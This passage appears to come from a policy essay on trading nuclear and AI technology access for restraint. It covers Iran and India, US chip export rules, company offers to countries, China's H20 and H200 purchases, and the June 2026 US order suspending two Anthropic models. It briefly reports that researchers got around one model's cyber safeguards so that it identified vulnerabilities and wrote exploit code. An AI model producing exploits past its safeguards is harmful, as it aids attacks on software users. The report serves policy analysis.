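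Iran was more flexible about how much it enriched. Faucon, Ward and Holliday (2026) report in *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* that it offered to enrich to only 1.5% or to pause for some years, but objected to permanent limits. This could reflect a dispute about a right, or a government that wants to keep its options open. Iran would have given up little at the time by pausing, since American intelligence saw no effort to rebuild the plants bombed in 2025.

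The war led to a ceasefire in April 2026 and a memorandum in June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) says the memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and that the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. According to AzerNEWS's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026), the two sides would have 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, and talks would begin on a $300 billion fund for Iran's reconstruction. The memorandum soon broke down over control of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, so it never tested whether a very large sum could settle the nuclear dispute.

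In September, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Iran had offered to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party. By November, Araghchi was ruling out sending it abroad, according to *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* (Hindustan Times). He wanted a "good, honourable and lasting agreement" and asked what use a deal would be if war resumed two months later. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would get rid of the stockpile and never resume enrichment. On 1 December, a Qatari official said mediators were still trying to restart the talks, according to *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (The Times of Israel, 2026).

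Domestic politics may harden Iran's public position. Israel National News' *Iran may resume nuclear negotiations*, citing The New York Times, reports that the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, demanded American concessions on television but was more flexible in private with Qatari mediators. He may have been addressing the minority of Iranians who rejected any trade in the survey experiment described earlier, or he may equally have been bargaining. After two wars in nine months, security probably matters more to Iran's leaders than it did in 2006, which makes it even harder to tell how much rank matters.

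### India's exception

India had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and had lost most of its nuclear trade because of the test that used plutonium from CIRUS. On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek to restore that trade. Their joint statement called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" and said it should have the same benefits as other such states.

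Under the plan that followed, India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones. It put 14 of its 22 power reactors, some of them still under construction, under international inspection. It also promised to continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests and not to spread enrichment technology. It did not have to give up its weapons or stop making material for more, so the limits were much milder than those the treaty would have required or the United States later demanded of Iran.

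The United States had to change its own law and persuade the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from rules that barred most nuclear exports to it. The Group granted the exemption in September 2008, and the two countries signed their agreement the next month. India also got a strong guarantee of access to fuel. The United States agreed to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to last the lifetime of India's reactors, and to work with other suppliers, including Russia and France, to restore supplies if they were interrupted.

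India's rank improved only partly. It remained outside the treaty and was not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state. In 2016 China opposed its bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which left India able to buy from the Group's members but without a vote on the Group's rules. Still, India had an exemption that no other country outside the treaty had. Pakistan wanted similar terms from the United States and did not get them. This kind of recognition is difficult to offer widely, because part of its value is that few countries have it, and because every exception gives the countries that accepted the ordinary rule a new grievance.

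India had good material reasons to sign. A uranium shortage was forcing its reactors to run well below capacity, and the exemption let it buy fuel from several countries, including Canada. American companies gained much less. They have not completed a new power reactor in India since the agreement, partly because a 2010 law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. The agreement has survived anyway, which suggests that it did not depend on American reactors. Either the fuel or the recognition could have been reason enough for India to keep it.

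Both governments also had security reasons for the deal. Washington wanted a closer partner in Asia as China grew stronger, and India wanted American support without giving up its arsenal. Critics argued that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. If they were right, the agreement may have improved India's security as well as its standing.

The agreement raised India's rank, but many Indian politicians saw it as a loss of independence. The left-wing parties that supported Singh's government in parliament withdrew their support in July 2008 because they thought the agreement would tie India too closely to the United States. The main opposition party objected that it would restrict India's freedom to test weapons. Singh won the confidence vote that followed by 275 to 256, and a few different votes might have ended the agreement.

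### What three cases cannot prove

These cases are well known because governments argued openly about rank, so they don't show how often compensation succeeds without a public dispute. The Washington Treaty allowed France and Italy 175,000 tons each, a third of the American limit and well below Japan's, but neither left the treaty as Japan did. A study of every country that accepted an unequal limit might find that most stayed, with or without compensation.

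The cases also do not isolate the effect of recognition. India's case does not show that Iran would have accepted a more respectful deal, because the offer to India combined recognition with a much weaker limit, and India already had nuclear weapons and a friendly relationship with the country making the offer. Nobody offered Iran those terms. Doing so would have meant tolerating an Iranian bomb, which would have changed Iran's security far more than its standing.

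How long each agreement lasted is also weak evidence of whether the compensation satisfied its recipient. The Washington Treaty outlasted the politicians who negotiated it and ended when Japan had different leaders and larger ambitions. The 2015 agreement with Iran broke down because the United States, which had offered sanctions relief, withdrew. India's agreement might have ended quickly if India had tested another nuclear weapon, because American law would then have cut off cooperation.

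The cases can still disprove absolute claims. Japan resented its rank but stayed in the Washington Treaty for well over a decade, so material compensation sometimes works despite resentment. Iran refused free supplies, so they are not always enough. But none of the three governments had to choose between two offers that differed only in whether they treated it as an equal.

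## What governments and companies have offered since 2023

Governments and companies have made many offers of AI technology since 2023, but rarely to the countries whose AI development they have tried to limit. The best-documented offers leave the recipient free to train any model it can, though several attach other conditions, usually about China. China, whose AI development the US government most wants to slow, has mainly faced export controls with no compensation.

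### Microsoft, G42 and Chinese equipment

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. G42 would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join its board. American officials had worried that G42's Chinese suppliers and partners might obtain American technology, so G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

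An inspector can more easily check whether a company has replaced its Huawei hardware than whether its engineers still share what they know with a former partner. Microsoft could watch for such sharing to some extent through its cloud service and its board seat. By its own account, it could also seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in Emirati courts.

G42 had less protection against the American government. It had accepted its side of the deal before it knew how many chips it would get. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the Biden administration spent months helping to broker the deal but never reached a broader agreement with the United Arab Emirates, while Microsoft and the Emiratis waited for export licences.

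The arrangement restricted G42's choice of suppliers but not its AI development. G42 has kept expanding, and in February 2026 it joined a project to build a supercomputer in India, according to The National's *The New Delhi Declaration will help the Global South fight AI colonialism* (2026).

### The diffusion rule and its three groups

The Biden administration published its AI diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips or the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination.

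| Group | Countries | Advanced chips | Ways to get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No licence needed | Not needed |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel and Poland | The equivalent of 50,000 H100s per country from 2025 to 2027 | An agreement with Washington, or an approved data-centre operator |
| Arms-embargoed | Countries such as China and Russia | Already banned | None |

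The US government would have enforced the caps through export licences. A data-centre operator could exceed them if it met strict security standards and reported regularly. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), operators approved to build around the world had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and favoured countries. They could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. A company in the middle group could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and Carnegie warned that a buyer could accumulate far more through several shell companies.

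The rule was aimed at the very largest data centres, and its cap would have left most countries able to train substantial models. At the rate used earlier for H100s, 50,000 of them working together would need less than five days to match the computation used to train GPT-4, and less than six hours to reach 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which the MIRI draft would stop new training.

The rule would have capped how many American chips each middle-group country could import, but no such country promised to limit its own AI development. Each could have trained whatever it liked on those chips or on Chinese ones. The closest thing to an exchange was an optional government-to-government agreement, which would have doubled the cap for a country that adopted American security standards. At 2025 prices, the country could then have spent roughly another $1.6 billion on chips, but this was only relief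 from a restriction that Washington had just created.

Several partners objected anyway. India and Israel complained that they were not in the favoured group, which included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Carnegie thought that a cap of 50,000 chips would cover much of the commercial demand in most countries, although India was likely to reach its cap quickly. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, announced that it would repeal the rule. It cited the tensions caused by relegating trading partners to "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

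This looks like a complaint about status, since the cap would have affected few countries in the short term. But BIS was defending a decision that American chip companies had lobbied for, and it also said that the rule burdened industry and "stifled American innovation". The governments that complained may also have feared that investors would avoid countries with a cap.

Carnegie recommended enlarging the favoured group and telling other countries they could negotiate entry. It expected this to give Washington more leverage and weaken the impression that the policy would permanently exclude the Global South. Moving into the favoured group would address a country's grievance about rank, whereas doubling its cap to 100,000 chips would still have left it in the second group.

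### Limits on who can rent the chips

BIS never enforced the diffusion rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026, in a new rule about renting chips. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

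Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to about 760 H100s. In a year, that many H100s could perform slightly more computation than GPT-4's training took. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before it ships anything. If a data centre later starts giving a Chinese company more than the set amount, it needs permission at that point, even for chips it has already installed.

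The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS considers the risk of diversion to countries such as China unacceptable in all five, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list.

None of this limits what Malaysia may train for itself if it can get the chips. But its data centres may lose their Chinese customers, and nobody has offered to replace that income.

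The frequent policy changes are also a warning to any country considering a long-term bargain. In less than two years, Washington told Malaysia to expect a cap on its chips, then no cap, and then a licence requirement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS described the new rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the law firm takes as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it. The terms of a bargain that relies on such rules could change whenever one side of that dispute prevails.

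### The American AI Exports Program

In Executive Order 14320, President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of American AI. The International Trade Administration (2025) sought comments on it that October. A call for proposals followed in April 2026, inviting groups of companies to offer a complete package of chips and data-centre services, data systems, models, security and applications. In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups, and American diplomats will present their packages to foreign buyers as a "menu" (Stan 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

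By then it was called the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers to AI. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an October cable that extended the change to emails, speeches and job titles. The new name does not mean the packages contain more than ordinary AI products.

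Most of the conditions apply to the sellers. According to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), at least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and American owners should normally control the models. A package may not include an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. A Chinese-owned company may not be a consortium member, a subcontractor or the local installer. Applicants submit ownership details, and officials decide case by case whether a package serves the national interest.

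The call for proposals includes no limits on buyers' own AI development. In exceptional cases, it lets a foreign "national champion" supply the models or most of the hardware for a package sold in its home country. A government with a promising AI company might get American help to develop that company, though the US government decides which companies qualify.

Buyers get no promise of lasting access. Selected sellers get referrals for federal financing and priority in export-licence reviews, but the call for proposals states that selection guarantees neither a licence nor a loan. A buyer that wants protection against losing access has to negotiate it with the sellers, who cannot bind their government.

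The programme's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. Applicants have a stronger case if they target countries that are choosing between American and Chinese suppliers. Washington does not ask these countries to limit AI development because it expects to gain market share, and a country that stopped building AI would buy fewer American chips.

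### Pax Silica and trade agreements

*What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) describes Pax Silica as an American-organised alliance to secure critical minerals and cooperate on AI infrastructure. The paper presents it as a particularly stark case of countries offering their resources, land and populations to help others expand AI. The alliance asks members to cooperate on supply chains, and they may benefit from investment and closer ties with the leading chip producers. The United States gets more reliable supplies. India signed the Pax Silica declaration in early 2026.

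The draft State Department letter would add a demand for loyalty, but still no limit on AI development. It would be easy to check whether a government had joined a Chinese-led organisation, but much harder to check whether its companies had quietly adopted Chinese models.

Recent trade agreements contain other conditions. Chandrasekhar and Ávila write that American agreements with India and Indonesia, and the European Union's agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur, require signatories to let data flow freely and to protect trade secrets more strictly, but contain no real commitment to transfer technology. Such terms could make it harder for a country to build its own AI industry, for instance if it wanted to keep valuable data at home for local developers, though they would restrict AI development much less directly than a limit on training.

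### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 to help governments adopt AI and build data centres. The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life* reports that eleven countries had joined by January 2026, each on different terms. The table's final column is inferred from who owns what.

| Country | Main offer | What would remain if OpenAI withdrew |
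|---|---|---|
| Estonia | ChatGPT Edu in secondary schools | What teachers and pupils had learned |
| Norway, UAE | Data centres built with other companies, with OpenAI as first customer | The buildings, without their first customer |
| India | A data centre owned by the Tata Group; over 100,000 education licences | The data centre and trained staff |
| Singapore | Over S$300 million from OpenAI, including an AI laboratory | Trained staff and whatever OpenAI had paid for |
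| Malta | Free ChatGPT Plus for citizens | Very little |
| Chile | Training for civil servants and help for startups | The skills they had gained |

The country keeps the buildings and skills but not the models, which stay with OpenAI. This division matters even in a project as large as India's. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI wants to make India central* (2026) reports that OpenAI will first use 100 megawatts of Tata's new data-centre capacity and may expand to 1 gigawatt. India's data centres had a total operating capacity of only 1.6 gigawatts. OpenAI's most advanced models would run in India, so sensitive data could stay in the country.

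But the models would remain proprietary, and OpenAI or the American government could withdraw them even if they were hosted locally. India would have some leverage, because it could shut down a site OpenAI depended on. That might deter OpenAI from leaving over a commercial dispute, but it probably would not deter the American government during a security crisis.

The UAE has more leverage because it also supplies capital. When the US government backed a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the UAE committed to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own and to prevent American technology from reaching other countries. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region have discussed joining a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI. OpenAI would have good reason to keep such an investor happy.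 The money here flows from the recipient of AI access to the provider, whereas a side payment for restraint would flow from the provider to the recipient.

In Argentina the offer was still tentative. OpenAI's *Argentina’s AI opportunity* (2025) announced a hoped-for data centre led by another company, Sur Energy.

### Chile's memorandum

Chile signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 17 November 2026, and officials, journalists and opposition politicians have all discussed its terms. The science ministry and OpenAI will explore the use of AI in government offices, train civil servants and support startups. OpenAI says the American SI Exports Program supports the partnership. The company also says the two sides will agree separately on access to its technology, so the memorandum does not guarantee access to any model.

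Chile's government says its agreement with OpenAI is non-binding and commits the country to no investment, purchases or exclusivity, according to Infobae's *Gobierno de Kast firma acuerdo con OpenAI y genera dudas* (2026). El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026) reports that the first phase is free, but that public bodies will have to pay for any specific projects they want afterwards. A non-binding agreement leaves Chile free to withdraw but gives it no remedy if OpenAI loses interest.

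Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026) says the ministry and OpenAI will sit on a joint committee, which will meet monthly at first and choose the first agencies and uses. Gael Yeomans, an opposition deputy, objected that a supplier would help define the state's needs before any competitive tender. She also wanted to see the text of the agreement, which the government had not published. A country can evidently give up some control over its decisions without accepting any limit on the AI it builds.

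Chile is also developing its own AI. In February 2026 its national AI centre launched Latam-GPT, an open model for Latin America, with support from the same ministry that later signed with OpenAI. More than 30 institutions were taking part, according to Marca Chile (2026). President Gabriel Boric, who left office the following month, said "We're at the table — we're not on the menu", quoted in Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT*. His successor's government evidently sees no conflict between developing a national model and accepting American help. That might change if OpenAI or Washington asked it to close Latam-GPT in return for that help, but neither has.

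### Other companies

Other American companies have made similar offers. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the British government in February 2025 and later began a pilot for teachers in Iceland. Google has given students in several countries a free year of its paid AI service. These offers provide training and access. The companies have a good commercial reason to make them without asking for limits on AI development in return, since a government that uses their products may become a paying customer.

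Nvidia's chip exports come with firmer conditions because they need licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. These conditions protect the chips from theft or resale but do not restrict the size of the models either company may train.

Microsoft has come closest to an access guarantee. In April 2025 it promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and offered to put the promise in its contracts with European governments. It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland, so that European partners could keep services running if it lost. The promise is more specific than anything in the OpenAI agreements described above, but it covers cloud services in general, and Microsoft might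 have to obey an American order while fighting it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Europe gave up nothing in return. Microsoft made the promise to keep customers who were worried about depending on American suppliers.

### China's offers

Chinese leaders have offered developing countries technology and membership in a new international AI organisation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. In June 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was speeding up its creation and invited all countries to join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that G7 leaders finished a summit the same day, at which they had discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models.

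The United States decides which governments qualify as trusted partners, whereas China's organisation is open to everyone. Joining it therefore carries less prestige, but no government risks the embarrassment of being refused. China would probably still have a great deal of influence over an organisation it founded and hosted, and open membership does not guarantee an equal vote.

At the BRICS summit in September 2026, President Xi Jinping proposed that members develop open-source AI together, with pooled computing power, shared foundation models and joint training programmes. An editorial in Hindustan Times compares using closed American models to renting and using open-weight models to owning, which requires more infrastructure. It calls Xi's pitch "compelling" for countries whose languages and public services are not a priority for Californian companies.

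The editorial also doubts that a Chinese-led group could avoid China's requirement that models within its jurisdiction align with state objectives. Users of an open-weight model can retrain it, but they may not notice every bias its developer built in. India and France have proposed a third approach that combines open infrastructure with democratic values and privacy. This may suit many governments better, but they would still need someone to supply the chips and a strong model.

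China's offers don't fully guarantee access either. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing their next open-weight model, which would hurt a country that had planned on regular free releases. Pooled computing power could be easier to withdraw, depending on where the chips were.

### How a free alternative changes the price

Giving a country AI benefits without asking for limits in return increases what it will require to accept limits. In the bargaining example, Country B required at least 40, and Country A would offer up to 50. Suppose a third country gives B a free open model, and B can build on it to raise the value of unrestricted development from 100 to 115. B then requires at least 55, which is more than A will offer, so there is no deal.

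The result depends on whether the agreement lets B use the free model as well. If B may run it without developing it further, and this raises the value of access under the limit from 60 to 70, the least B would accept falls to 45 and the deal is possible again. An agreement that limited training but allowed models from any source would therefore require a smaller offer to B than one that also required B to use only the provider's models.

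The United States has mostly demanded loyalty in exchange for its technology. G42 had to remove Chinese equipment, the export packages exclude Chinese models, and the draft Pax Silica letter would rule out membership in some rival groups. Recipients will accept only so many conditions, so if the United States later wanted the same countries to limit AI training, it might have to drop some of these demands or offer much more.

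A free model, like any second supplier, makes a country less afraid of being cut off but harder to punish if it breaks its promise. Whether this helps or harms the agreement overall probably depends on how close the free models are to the frontier. A weak model would keep hospitals and offices running after a cut-off, while one near the frontier would give the country a head start in building its own models.

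In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They did not agree to exchange access for limits, but they could use the dialogue to negotiate a common condition for access, as nuclear suppliers did.

### What recipients have asked for

Governments adopted the New Delhi declaration at India's AI summit in February 2026. Its aims are mainly benefits, which Chandrasekhar and Ávila list as wider use of AI, better access to AI resources such as research infrastructure, open-source technology where appropriate, secure systems and more training for the public. By early March it had 91 signatories, including rivals such as the United States, China and Russia, which could all sign partly because the declaration is non-binding and requires little of them.

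In Chandrasekhar and Ávila's summary, better access to resources would let countries "develop and deploy" AI systems. A limit on development conflicts with that goal. A donor that provided computing power on condition that nobody used it to train large models would meet only half of the request.

Offers of votes or vetoes are less prominent. The National praised the declaration for insisting that AI should not be concentrated in a few hands, but the newspaper worried that people in poorer countries might become dependent consumers of technology that does not really serve them. It also quoted Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the United Nations' advisory body on AI, calling the exclusion of non-Western perspectives from global AI frameworks a "new way of techno-colonialism". More computing power would not answer her objection, which is about who writes the rules.

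The BRICS governments have asked more directly for a say. Their July 2025 statement on AI governance called for a process centred on the United Nations, with proper representation for developing countries, and for wider access to technology. Governments can easily ask for both a say and access because nobody has yet asked them to choose. India has gone furthest in taking what each side offers. It has joined Pax Silica, is hosting OpenAI's models, belongs to BRICS and is promoting an alternative with France. A demand to limit AI development would make this balancing harder and show which of these benefits India values most.

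## Two recent tests: chips for China and models for allies

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying an American chip that Washington had just allowed back on sale. A year later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models. Both events are relevant to offers of AI benefits in exchange for restraint, because a government considering such an offer would want to know what the offer implies about its rank and who can take the benefit away. Neither event was itself a negotiated exchange. The United States did not ask China to limit its AI development in return for the chips, which Chinese companies would have had to pay for anyway, and the foreign users of Anthropic's models had not accepted a limit either.

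### The H20 and the "addicted" remark

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia made a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market, but the Trump administration blocked that too in April 2025, then allowed it again on 14 July. ARPU, a newsletter, describes the reversal as part of a truce in which Beijing agreed to resume exporting some rare-earth minerals. On this account, China got relief from a restriction only three months old in exchange for a concession on trade rather than a limit on AI development.

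The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the policy on CNBC. He said the United States did not sell China its best products, "not our second-best stuff, not even our third-best". It wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* notes that the word "addicted" has strong undertones in China, presumably because of the nineteenth-century opium trade.

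About a week later, according to TipRanks, China's internet regulator sent large technology companies an informal notice known as "window guidance". Fortune (2025) reported that the same regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. On 21 August the Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks "insulting". According to the newspaper's account, relayed in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, the internet regulator and two economic ministries responded by stepping up their efforts to steer companies towards Chinese chips.

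The dates are fairly secure, but the cause is not. *China scrutiny of Nvidia chips sparked by ’insulting’ remarks from US official* (2025) shows that the Financial Times relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the regulators' action. The many outlets that carried the story were repeating that one report. On its own website, the regulator published a concern about security.

### Insult, security or domestic chips

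The timing fits the insult explanation, since the notice went out within days of the interview. But Lutnick also said he wanted Chinese customers to become dependent, which gave them a good reason to look for another supplier whether or not they felt insulted. "Not even our third-best" is closer to a pure insult, but Chinese companies could also infer from it that they would stay behind if they relied on American chips. So a government that did not care about rank might also have bought less after the interview.

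The security explanation is that Washington might be able to track H20s or turn them off remotely. The regulator demanded an explanation from Nvidia, but that does not show that it found a hidden switch. The fear was still reasonable, because several of the proposed AI agreements would put location checks and kill-switches into chips, and a Chinese official who read them would know what to look for. Washington had also just stopped and restarted H20 sales within three months, so a company that built its data centres around the chip could not count on buying more.

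China also had an industrial reason to discourage purchases. Tom's Hardware points out that it had been trying for several years to move away from foreign chips. Orders that Chinese companies did not place with Nvidia might go to Chinese manufacturers. On this view, officials already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and Lutnick gave them an excuse to insist on it.

A sceptic might add that Beijing could have complained about the fourth-best chip to get a better one. Washington offered a better chip within five months, and Beijing's response is the best available evidence of its motives in the summer.

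### A better chip, mostly left in Hong Kong

The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. In December 2025, after meeting President Xi, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips that American customers bought for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which faced a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

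*US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, by Eastland and Ford, reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed the sale of 272,000 older-generation processors from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to four Chinese companies, including 150,000 to Tencent. Few had been delivered by 14 July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of American export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200s, as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

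By then Beijing was the main obstacle. In August, ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences, but most of the chips that Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). About 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

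On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed chips of the same generation to China. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost only $4,000. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s sold in mainland China for about $900,000 by the end of October, roughly three times its price a year earlier. The earlier price was nearly $40,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy around 64,000 chips, which fits reports that several companies had about 10,000 each. Most of the stockpile was probably still unsold, unless Nvidia counted the sales in another quarter or the stockpile estimate,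 which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

Either way, Beijing let in only a small part of what Washington was willing to sell. This counts against both explanations of its complaint about the H20, at least as complete ones. If Beijing had mainly objected to the H20's low quality, the much better H200 should have largely satisfied it. If it had complained as a tactic to get a better chip, it should have accepted the H200 once it became available.

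China's restrictions on the H200 fit industrial policy much better. CNA cites a July report by The Information that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000, but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference. The H200 is particularly useful for training, and Chinese chips could not yet match it. A government that lets in foreign chips mainly where domestic ones fall short is probably protecting its chip industry. The policy could also have a security purpose, since losing the chips used for inference could interrupt services that people depend on every day, while losing foreign chips used for training would delay a training run.

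Chinese companies seem to have wanted American chips much more than their government did. They paid three times the old price on the unofficial market. CNA also cites a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If the quality of the American offer caused offence, it did not deter these companies from ordering. However, Beijing could still stop the cards at the border.

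The H200 is an imperfect test of how the H20 would have fared without Lutnick's remark, because Chinese chipmakers had another year to improve and the American conditions brought problems of their own. Officials who suspected hidden switches might not welcome a rule that sent every chip through an American laboratory, and some might have resented the tariff. It is also unclear who ended the trade. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Kress spoke a day after Washington announced its new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures to that rule.

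Most likely, Lutnick's remark made China's refusal quicker and easier to justify, but China's desire for independence would have limited purchases sooner or later. For an AI agreement, this suggests that courtesy matters but can't make up for an offer whose purpose is to keep the recipient dependent. The episode provides little evidence on whether payments offend, as they did in some of the survey experiments, because nobody was offering to pay China.

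### The order of 12 June 2026

The Chinese regulator feared that the US government could switch off a chip in another country. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop foreigners from using a hosted model. Many of the users who lost access were in allied countries or in the United States.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. Before the order, Anthropic had given access to Mythos to organisations in "more than 15 countries", including healthcare, power and water providers, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

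The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

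The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic's own tests then found that many less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with access to those models could check it.

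Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on surveillance and weapons, and the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that Anthropic's chief executive had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House, received a similar request and limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. That makes a real security concern more plausible, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

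A foreign user has reason to care which explanation is right. Engineers can fix a security flaw, and access can then return, but a quarrel between a company and its government could start again at any time over matters that have nothing to do with the user.

### Who counted as a trusted partner

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Diplomats told Reuters that several countries' representatives discussed wider access with the Americans, mainly with Lutnick, at the opening dinner on 15 June. Under the plan, the United States would let "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models, partly to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. One diplomat said the partners might be countries or companies. *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access* (Li, 2026) describes the dispute as one over who may use the best models, on what conditions,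 and whether governments can switch them off.

The first organisations to benefit from the label were American. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that it could release Mythos to "certain trusted partners". According to Bove, the approved group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies based in the United States. On 30 June the government lifted its controls on Fable, which became available again worldwide the next day.

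NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5* reported in early July that foreign users of Mythos, including the European Commission, were still waiting to learn what would happen to them. The EU had lobbied for Mythos before the order, and in late May Anthropic had proposed giving access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but would not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

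| User and model | Before the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
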